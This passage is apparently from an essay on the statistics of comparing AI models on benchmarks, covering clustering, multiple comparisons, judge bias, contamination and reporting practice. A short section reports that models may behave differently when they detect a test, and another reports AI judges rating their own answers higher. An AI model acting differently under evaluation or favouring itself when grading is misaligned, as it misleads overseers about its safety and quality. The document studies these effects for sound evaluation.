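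Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores in their simulations from the same distributions that they used as priors. This also gives the Bayesian methods an advantage, because it guarantees that their intervals have the right coverage on average. When the researchers drew the scores from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Bowyer and colleagues don't give a sample size above which the usual formula is safe, because that depends on the data. Wang interprets their results as showing that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails.

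### Related questions

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten separate ones. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for this case. For a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts the average difference from the difference on each question and adds up the results within each cluster. If T_c is the total for cluster *c*, then

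SE = sqrt(sum of T_c² over all clusters) / n

If the questions in a cluster are independent, their deviations tend to cancel when added together, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. The totals are larger when the deviations are positively correlated, which increases the standard error. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models' scores on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages.

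| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Since precision depends on the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions measure a model's score about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would. RACE-H loses much less precision, as its questions are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

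These ratios are for single scores. In a paired comparison, a passage that is equally hard for both models does no harm, and clustering matters only if A's lead varies from passage to passage. If every cluster has *m* questions and the differences on two questions from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the small benchmark's 1,000 questions come from 100 passages with ten questions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, which changes all the results:

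| | Independent questions | Ten questions per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 1.45 | 1.99 |
| p-value | 0.038 | 0.13 |
| 95% confidence interval (points) | 0.2 to 5.8 | −0.9 to 6.9 |
| Probability that A is better by more than 1 point (flat prior) | 0.92 | 0.84 |

An evaluator who ignored the passages would be overconfident with any of the three methods.

Kotawala made this correction for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. The number of unresolved gaps between neighbours rose from 4 to 6 out of 9. The typical correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with clusters this large, that nearly doubles the variance. The fourth- and fifth-place models were 6.6 points apart, and much of that gap came from particular subjects. The number of questions needed to resolve the gap rose from 432 to 13,621, more than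 the benchmark contains, though the gap would still be significant at the 0.05 level, with a p-value of roughly 0.008. The 1.9-point gap between fifth and sixth place would lose its significance, as its p-value rises from 0.00006 to about 0.12.

Whether this correction is right depends on what the scores should represent. If the 14 subjects are a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, a different sample could have favoured another model, and the evaluator should allow for that. If the evaluator wants to know only about these 14 subjects, in these proportions, the differences between them add no sampling error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) illustrates this with MATH-500, a set of 500 problems sorted by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when each simulated sample contained only some of the categories,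 and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of categories.

Kotawala's count of unresolved gaps also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half gives 5, and grouping by difficulty gives 9. The second result is hard to interpret, because a new version of the benchmark is unlikely to leave out all the easy questions.

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters, because the evaluator has to estimate the variation between clusters from only a handful of them. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its templates for school mathematics problems. Every sample had 100 problems, but the number of templates differed. The last column gives results for a bootstrap that redraws whole templates, the resampling counterpart of the clustered standard error.

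| Templates × variants | Typical error in the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

Resampling questions by source fails when they all come from one source. Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single repository in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Resampling that repository always returns the same 40 tasks, so the interval had no width and its coverage was zero.

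Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other questions. On GSM-Symbolic it was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten variants per template, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the samples with fewer templates. But with ten templates, the interval then extends about 18 points on either side of the score, which is too wide for most comparisons, so it would have been far better to choose more templates at the start.

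The repair also failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Qiu ran the GSM-Symbolic tests with one small mathematics model and studied single scores, so the figures could differ considerably when two models are compared.

### Repeated answers

Several answers to the same question also form a cluster. Suppose A and B each answer the small benchmark's questions ten times, and the standard error from prediction noise (randomness in the answers) is twice the one from data noise (the choice of questions), which Wang found is typical of MATH500. An evaluator who treats the results as 10,000 separate questions gets a standard error of 0.46 points. Averaging the ten answers to each question first gives the correct standard error, 0.77 points. 95% intervals based on the smaller figure would contain the true difference only about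 76% of the time.

Repeated answers are still worth having, and more so when the models are similar. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the answers was about six times the one from the questions. If A and B had these ratios, averaging would reduce the standard error of their difference on the small benchmark as follows:

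| Answers per question | Prediction noise twice the data noise (points) | Prediction noise six times the data noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 0.65 | 0.24 |

With a ratio of six, asking each question 36 times is as good as having 18 times as many questions. In Wang's comparison of the two training runs, averaging results over five successive versions of each model raised the z value from 1.7 to 3.5.

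Miller shows that lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can reduce this noise but increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions then triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang similarly found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

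Averaging can make very small differences significant, so the critics' main objection to the test applies here too. Wang imagines two models with a 60% and a 61% chance of success on each of 100 true-or-false questions. With enough answers per question, the difference is significant. But if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%. Wang concludes that evaluators also need a standard for how large a difference matters.

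### Many comparisons and the top scorer

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that at least one of a set of tests rejects a true null hypothesis. For eight independent tests at the 0.05 level, it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Comparing every pair of ten equally good models takes 45 tests. Each model appears in nine of them, so the tests are not independent, but if the models' scores are equally variable and equally correlated, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 63%.

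Evaluators can get the direction of a difference wrong even if, as critics such as Schmidt and Cohen argue, the exact null is never true and so none of these tests would wrongly reject it. For two nearly equal models, the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is close to 2.5%. Across eight independent comparisons of this kind, the chance of at least one such error is close to 18%.

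The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, the level drops from 0.05 to about 0.001, and the interval for A's lead on the small benchmark widens to between −1.7 and 7.7 points. When Kotawala applied this correction to the 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 11 to 14.

Which correction an evaluator uses matters less than whether they use one, because more refined methods gain little over Bonferroni. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for how the tests are related, for 30 or more questions, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer questions or very lopsided results. In simulations with right-or-wrong scores, the best model differed significantly from all its rivals in about 23% of cases under either method, compared with 21% under Bonferroni.

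None of these corrections changes the estimated lead, which is too large on average if the evaluator picked the leader for its high score. Suppose ten models have the same true score, and the observed difference between any two has the small benchmark's standard error of 1.45 points. On average, the top model will score 1.6 points above the mean of the ten and 3.1 points above the bottom model. A's 3-point lead over B would be typical if they were the top and bottom models in such a group. An evaluator can avoid this bias by retesting the leader and its rivals on new questions.

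In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) recommend changing the estimates themselves. They agree with the critics that effects are rarely exactly zero, and worry more about getting an effect's sign or size wrong. Noisy data produce more large estimates, so an evaluator who searches them for the largest gap is likely to find an exaggerated one.

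Their example is a programme for premature and underweight babies that ran at eight sites. When the programme's effect on test scores was estimated separately for each site, the 95% interval excluded zero at seven of them. A Bonferroni correction widened the intervals, and five still excluded zero. A hierarchical model instead pulls the estimates towards each other.

On a leaderboard, the strength of the pull depends on how much the models' true scores seem to vary. Suppose A and B are two of ten models, and write τ for the standard deviation of the true scores in points. The estimated lead is then the observed lead multiplied by

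τ² / (τ² + 1.05)

where 1.05 is half the squared standard error of a difference. If τ is 3 points, A's estimated lead is 2.7 points and the probability that A is better is about 0.98. If τ is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points and the probability to 0.82. The evaluator estimates τ from the leaderboard itself. When all ten models are equally good, their scores vary about as much as chance alone would produce, so the estimate of τ is usually small and the apparent leader loses most of its lead.

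Pooling works well only when the evaluator can treat the true scores as draws from a common distribution, and Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that this puts more of a burden on the statistical model. Suppose nine models are nearly equal and a tenth is 20 points worse. The tenth model raises τ to more than 6 points, and with a normal distribution for the true scores, pooling shrinks the observed gaps among the other nine by only about 3%. The evaluator would do better to analyse the tenth model separately or use a distribution that allows for outliers. Three or four models also provide too little information to estimate τ well, so the prior for τ matters more.

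A Bayesian analysis doesn't provide this protection automatically. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that it is unclear whether researchers can just repeat a Bayesian test for every pair, and says that multiple comparisons need a hierarchical model. With a separate flat prior for each pair, the posterior probabilities that one model is better correspond to one-sided p-values, so picking the highest is as misleading as picking the lowest p-value. Even a hierarchical model can't correct for unreported results. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model and reports only the best, the analysis leaves out the other 19.

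### Leaderboards that keep growing

Public leaderboards often add new models, and people may check the results after every addition. Kotawala's test for repeated checking uses a running measure of the evidence against the exact null. If the null is true, the chance that this measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone looks. This standard is stricter than that of a single test. The gap between fifth and sixth place on MMLU-Pro has a p-value of about 0.00006 in a single test, but Kotawala counts it as unresolved under continuous monitoring.

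This test suits an evaluator who keeps adding questions and could stop whenever the result looks good. Most leaderboards keep the same questions and add models, so the number of comparisons grows but the amount of data on each pair of models does not. Their maintainers would get more use from a family-wise correction or a hierarchical model that they update with each new entry.

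## Errors that no interval or probability includes

An evaluator can do all the statistics correctly and still recommend the worse model. P-values, confidence intervals and posterior probabilities describe chance error, which varies from one sample to the next. They usually assume that the measurement is right on average, so they leave out *systematic error*, or bias, which pushes the result in the same direction every time.

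If a bias of *b* favours A, the observed difference estimates δ + *b* instead of δ. Adding questions shrinks the standard error but leaves *b* unchanged, so a bigger benchmark produces a narrower interval around the wrong value.

Suppose B is truly 1 point better than A, but the grading favours A by 2 points. A will then appear to lead by 1 point on average. If the graded results disagree on 21% of questions, as in the small benchmark, the evaluator can expect the following:

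| Questions | Typical 95% interval for A's lead (points) | Intervals that contain the true value, −1 | Evaluator wrongly concludes that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.8 to 3.8 | 72% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0% | nearly 100% |

Without bias, the rate of wrong-sign errors would be at most 2.5%. With bias, a Bayesian with a flat prior would do no better than the test, and on the largest benchmark would typically be more than 99.9% sure that A is ahead. Bias alone will also make the test reject the exact null when two models have exactly equal true scores, given enough questions.

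Bias does this harm only when it affects the two models differently. If a grader gives both models 5 points too many, the difference between them stays the same.

### AI judges that favour some answers

Evaluators often use a language model to grade answers that a program can't check. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

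All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Averaging the rankings of all eight judges would cut this advantage to about 0.15 positions. Much of the remainder would cancel when models are compared, since every model would be judged once by itself, but some would be left because some models favoured themselves much more than others.

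Detailed grading criteria don't stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that check answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. On a programming benchmark where the correct verdicts were known, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. But 97% of its verdicts were correct, so such mistakes were rare.

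Judges also favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open models and found that a judge from the same family raised a model's win rate by 6.7 percentage points. The paper compares this with the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, which was 1.09 points. The order of the answers mattered even more. Swapping the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

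### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its grades with human grades on a small sample. If agreement is high, they run significance tests on the judge's scores as if humans had given them. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* examines what happens when the judge is biased and there is no true difference.

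In simulations with many kinds of judge bias, nine standard tests gave false positives in 15% to 17% of cases on average, instead of the intended 5%. With real AI judges, the rates were between 57% and 97%, but Arawjo deliberately made this check severe by using a different judge for each group of scores. Those rates therefore reflect how much judges differ more than how often an ordinary study with one judge goes wrong.

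For ratings on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level often described as "almost perfect", and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. The table at the start of this section suggests that this happens because a consistent judge produces a small standard error, which makes a small bias significant, whereas an erratic judge's large standard error would hide the same bias. For right-or-wrong grades, higher agreement did reduce the false positive rate, but it could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

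Arawjo demonstrates the problem using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI judges then graded the essays, and their average grades agreed with the human grades at 0.66, conventionally called "substantial". Yet the AI grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), including in three of the six pairwise comparisons. The judges had mainly overrated essays about being busy, by 0.15 points, and underrated those about distance learning, by 0.06.

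Arawjo chose these topics because the human scores were nearly equal, so the example doesn't show how common such false findings are. But the imaginary researcher follows what many would consider good practice, using several judges, random sampling and two human raters who don't know which topic group an essay belongs to. The same kind of false finding could occur if the researcher were comparing four AI models instead of four topics.

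### Correcting the judge with human grades

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses a small set of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. To compare models A and B, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. The AI judge grades both models' answers to a large set of *n* questions, which gives an average difference between the models.
2. The evaluator picks *m* further questions at random, and both the judge and human graders grade the answers to those.
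3. On these *m* questions, the evaluator subtracts the human difference between A and B from the judge's difference. The average result is an estimate of the judge's bias.
4. The evaluator subtracts this estimate from the difference in step 1.
5. The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets of questions.

If J is the judge's difference between A and B on a question and H is the human difference, then

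corrected difference = mean of J on *n* questions − mean of (J − H) on *m* questions

SE = sqrt(Var(J)/n + Var(J − H)/m)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the equivalent formulas for a single model's score and shows that the corrected estimate is right on average for any *n* and *m*.

Take the earlier case with 10,000 questions, where a judge with a 2-point bias puts A ahead by 1 point. Suppose human graders check 500 more questions, and J − H has a standard deviation of 30 points. The corrected estimate will average −1 point, which is the truth, and its standard error is

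sqrt(0.21/10,000 + 0.09/500) = 0.0142, or 1.42 points

A typical 95% interval now runs from −3.8 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.9 before. The evaluator can't tell which model is better, but is no longer confidently wrong. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human-graded questions, so having the judge grade another million questions would hardly help. The judge is still useful, because the human grades alone would give a standard error of 2.05 points.

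Arawjo's version also adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get, depending on how well they predict the human ones. With this correction, the nine tests had average false positive rates between 4% and 6% on both simulated and real judge scores. In the essay example, the correction raised the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.31. With the correction and 30 human grades per topic, adding the AI judges' grades for all 860 essays helped only about as much as adding 17 more human grades per topic.

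PPI depends on choosing the human-graded questions at random. It also fails if developers have already used those questions to improve the judge, because the judge will then look more accurate than it is. Finally, the correction preserves any bias in the human grades, for example if people, like the judge, prefer A's answers because of their length.

### Test questions seen in training

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, which is called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test, reproducing 96% of the HumanEval programming problems with their reference solutions.

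They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any question the model had reproduced:

| Model | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because the model could probably have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. Its HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4%, which is surely below its real ability. If the search found every leak, ERNIE's true score is between 6.6 points above Hy3's and 11.3 points below it. No confidence interval calculated from the original scores would show that range.

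Contamination matters less when it affects all models about equally. The same paper compared two AI agents on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, though some of the drop may be because the modified tasks are harder. Kimi's lead shrank by only 2.5 points, from 8.0 to 5.5, much less than either model's score fell.

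In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They ranked 47 older public models by their scores on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with paraphrases that the models were unlikely to have memorised. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

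This is reassuring for models that are far apart, but less so for close competitors. The method could reliably detect contamination only if it changed a model's score by at least 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark, and A's lead on the small benchmark is only 3.0 points. The models also predate those in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, where contamination was very uneven. Evaluators often can't resolve this by checking for leaks, either. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI's abilities, cites a systematic review that found no consistently reliable detection method.

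### Wrong answer keys

Grading errors can also be large. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them. Of those 138, at least 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. In one problem, the tests require a function name that isn't in the description, so correct solutions that use another name fail.

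That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If two models both fail all of them, the gap between the models looks smaller, so a lead of 3.0 points on the full benchmark would be 3.6 points on the sound problems. But a model that remembers the required name from its training data can pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and the model's reasoning on one of them showed knowledge of later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, so this kind of knowledge could put a model well ahead of an equally capable one that lacks it.

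### Software and prompts that suit one model

A comparison can be unfair even if the questions are private and the answer key is correct. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that an uncontaminated score can still be hard to interpret if the evaluator doesn't report the software used to run the model. AI agents need such software to run commands and edit files, and they also need memory and processing time.

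*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that computing resources alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 percentage points. Part of this effect cancels if both models run with the same resources, but it may not cancel at all if a developer gives its own model generous resources and compares the result with a rival's published score.

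Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a similar effect. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, computing environment and token limits in February 2026, so it re-evaluated key models and stopped showing the old results by default. Its software includes file-editing tools in the styles of Anthropic and OpenAI because these are widely used. A model trained with a third style of tool could be at a disadvantage even when every model runs under identical conditions. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI reports scores for combinations of model and agent software, which makes clear that the scores depend on both.

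### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. This matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive a user. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores may then overstate how safely a model acts in real use.

The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An evaluator comparing two models may therefore not know even the direction of the bias, and can't measure the bias by collecting more results from the same test.

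### Which questions does the interval cover?

The true score refers to a population of questions that Wang calls "unobservable", and few benchmarks are random samples of it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems selected from 1,699 that experts reviewed, all from 12 repositories. Epoch AI then left out 16 of these that did not run reliably on its computers. At best, the interval covers other problems that the same process might have produced.

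Some benchmark makers also select questions by looking at how models perform. For example, the latest version of Terminal-Bench removes "saturated" tasks, which current models nearly always solve. Suppose the makers of the small benchmark drop 500 of the 580 questions that both A and B got right. The other results stay the same:

| | All 1,000 questions | 500 easy questions removed |
|---|---|---|
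| Only A right | 120 | 120 |
| Only B right | 90 | 90 |
| Observed difference (points) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% confidence interval (points) | 0.2 to 5.8 | 0.3 to 11.7 |
| p-value | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The difference between the models doubles from one version of the benchmark to the other, although neither model has changed. The p-value stays the same because it depends almost entirely on the questions where the models disagree. This is an advantage of testing against zero, since "no difference" means the same thing on both versions and a margin of 1 point does not.

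The test has no such advantage when the mix of subjects changes. In the earlier example, A is 2 points better at algebra and 1 point worse at geometry. On a benchmark with equal numbers of algebra and geometry questions, A's true lead is 0.5 points. For a company whose questions are 20% algebra and 80% geometry, B is better by 0.4 points. If the company knows its own mix, it can reweight the results by subject. Otherwise, the benchmark's estimate of A's lead has a bias of 0.9 points for that company, and adding more questions in the same mix won't remove it.

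*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a model's average score on the kind of questions a benchmark contains and its ability on an ideal set free of contamination. An interval describes the average score, but people who read a benchmark's name, such as "reasoning" or "software engineering", usually want to know about the ability. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. A significant difference on that benchmark could reflect a real difference in what the models remember.

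### Allowing for bias in the analysis

Defenders of statistical methods could reply that evaluators can deal with many of these biases once they know about them. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that the tools already exist. One is PPI. Another is to deliberately vary the source of the bias, for example by swapping the order of answers, using judges from several companies or running each model with several agent programs.

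Suppose A's lead over B depends on the agent program, with a standard deviation of 2 points between programs. If the evaluator uses *k* programs picked at random from those in common use and averages the results, the standard error becomes approximately

SE_total = sqrt(SE² + 2²/k)

where SE is the ordinary standard error in points.

| | Small benchmark (points) | Large benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|
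| Ordinary standard error | 1.45 | 0.145 |
| Including the choice of program, one program | 2.47 | 2.01 |
| Including the choice of program, five programs | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Including the choice of program, twenty programs | 1.52 | 0.47 |

When an evaluator uses only one program, asking a hundred times as many questions barely improves the estimate. Trying other programs improves it far more, but only if they don't all favour the same model.

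A benchmark's makers can also remove some biases by design. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with spare resources to find resource limits that would not affect the scores. Contamination is harder to remove because an evaluator can't retrain a model without the leaked questions, though new questions can help.

Evaluators who can't measure a bias may still be able to set a plausible upper limit on it, which they can use as the margin in a minimum-effect test. If the bias is at most 2 points, A's 3-point lead on 10,000 questions is still convincing, because the p-value for a lead of 2 points or less is 0.015. On the small benchmark it is 0.25. Extending the confidence interval by 2 points at each end has the same effect. The interval becomes 0.1 to 5.9 points for the 10,000 questions and −1.8 to 7.8 points for the small benchmark.

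An ordinary interval therefore shows the least doubt an evaluator should have. If it includes zero, the evaluator can tell without investigating bias that the data don't settle which model is better. However, bias can also shift the interval, hiding a real difference as easily as creating a false one. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a judge that rewards long answers rated a system's new, plainer writing style 0.08 points worse than the old one on a 25-point scale, which looked like a tie. After correction with 15 human grades for each style, the new style was 1.43 points better, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

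## What evaluators report and how readers understand it

Critics of p-values expect readers to draw better conclusions from intervals or probabilities, but there is little direct evidence that readers do. Their argument also assumes that evaluators report p-values, while most benchmark papers report no measure of uncertainty.

### Counts from research papers

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues went through the 439 papers from ACL 2018, a leading conference on language processing, and counted how many used each method:

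| Method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| p-values | 73 | 17% |
| Confidence intervals | 6 | 1% |
| Posterior intervals | 0 | 0% |
| Bayes factors | 0 | 0% |

At least 360 of the papers (82%) used none of these methods. Some had no systems to compare, but almost all used "significant" or a variant of it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. It found that 16.0% of them "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", a figure people often cite for more recent work. A paper that gave standard errors without a test therefore counted.

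The wording has shifted in later use. Bean and colleagues write later in their paper that 16.0% "conducted any statistical testing", and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* restates this as the share that report any statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, keeps the original meaning and sensibly cautions that the figure doesn't imply that all the reported differences are noise.

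The 16% does not show whether researchers have moved from p-values to intervals since 2018, because Bean and colleagues did not count the two separately. Its closeness to the 17% for ACL 2018 also does not show that nothing has changed, since the 17% covers every kind of paper at one conference and the 16% covers only papers about benchmarks. The 16% is also approximate. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the review's categorical questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

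Some papers report a kind of uncertainty that isn't enough to tell which of two models is better. Bean and colleagues commend GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, for reporting standard deviations across several runs. These standard deviations show how much a score varies between runs on the same problems, but not how much it would change with different problems.

### Model releases, leaderboards and software

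Bean and colleagues' review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it doesn't cover announcements of new models. For these, Ian Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives an informal picture of practice in 2026. Arawjo had recently noticed more error bars in developers' charts, although many results still appear as bare averages. The examples vary a good deal:

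| Organisation | What its error bars show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Result of "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether the bar is a standard error or an interval |
| Google DeepMind | Standard errors, for a mathematics system made of several agents |
| Scale AI | An unspecified "range" |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, but labelled in only two views of the data |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, clearly labelled |

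Each of these bars describes one model, so none gives the interval on the difference that supporters of estimation ask for. None of the examples includes a p-value either. Readers of charts like these mostly compare bars by eye, which is less reliable than using an interval on the difference or a p-value.

If Anthropic's label means that the company resampled the attempts at each problem but kept the problems fixed, the error bars cover only prediction noise. In the earlier example where A and B answered each of the small benchmark's questions ten times, the standard error of A's lead was 0.77 points. Prediction noise alone would give 0.41, and the evaluator could make that figure as small as they liked by running more attempts.

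The software developers use to test their own applications often doesn't show how uncertain the results are. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that two widely used commercial tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, offer no measure of uncertainty. Another tool, LLM Comparator, displays 95% intervals but doesn't explain how it calculates them. The paper also criticizes Arawjo's own earlier project, ChainForge, because it draws bar charts without error bars, which can lead to overconfident decisions.

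### What official guidance asks for

Government bodies have begun to ask for measures of uncertainty, mostly intervals. In January 2026 NIST published draft voluntary guidance for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three main sections covers how to analyse and report results. Arawjo describes both NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute as calling for confidence intervals, but complains that neither says how to calculate them for small samples or for scores from AI judges.

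*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators report "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" (the last are Bayesian posterior intervals), without favoring any of the three. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so an evaluator could follow the advice and still publish one-standard-error bars that readers misjudge.

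The same document recommends a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many questions to use. Power is a property of a test, so evaluators who follow this advice need to choose a test, or an equivalent rule for reading the interval, when they plan the evaluation. This is true even if they never publish a p-value.

The guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED) is firmer. *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The Wilson method, which suits a sample of this size, gives these limits.

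However, ISED wrongly describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with different but similar questions. A repeat would have its own chance error, on top of the error in the first result. Over many pairs of evaluations, the second score falls inside the first one's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

ISED then compares this model with one that scores 87 and concludes from their overlapping intervals that, statistically, there may be "no reason to believe one is better than the other". But the data do provide weak evidence that the second model is better, with a probability of about 79% if we assume a flat prior and don't pair the answers.

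Separate intervals for two models' scores can also overlap when the difference between the scores is significant, as they do for A and B on the small benchmark. Evaluators who report intervals, as advised, can therefore make the same mistakes that critics blame on p-values.

### What researchers think a p-value means

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues also surveyed language-processing researchers. They invited about 450 people, chosen at random from the ACL 2018 proceedings, and 55 replied. Of those, 86% said they were at least fairly confident that they could interpret p-values, but only a small percentage of the confident respondents answered a basic question correctly.

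One of the two questions on p-values is poor evidence of this. It describes a new feature that raises a classifier's score from 38% to 39%, with a p-value above 0.05. The most popular answer was that an improvement this large had a greater than 1 in 20 probability of occurring by chance. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues mark that as wrong and "less than 1 in 20" as right, but they seem to have reversed the two. The popular answer is closer to correct, although it should have added "if the feature made no difference".

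The other question is sounder. It describes a classifier that improves from 38% to 45%, with the result significant at the 0.01 level. The most common answer was that the new classifier would have a 99% chance of winning again if the researchers repeated the experiment. The correct answer was that a 7-point margin would have a probability of at most 0.01 if the two classifiers were equally good.

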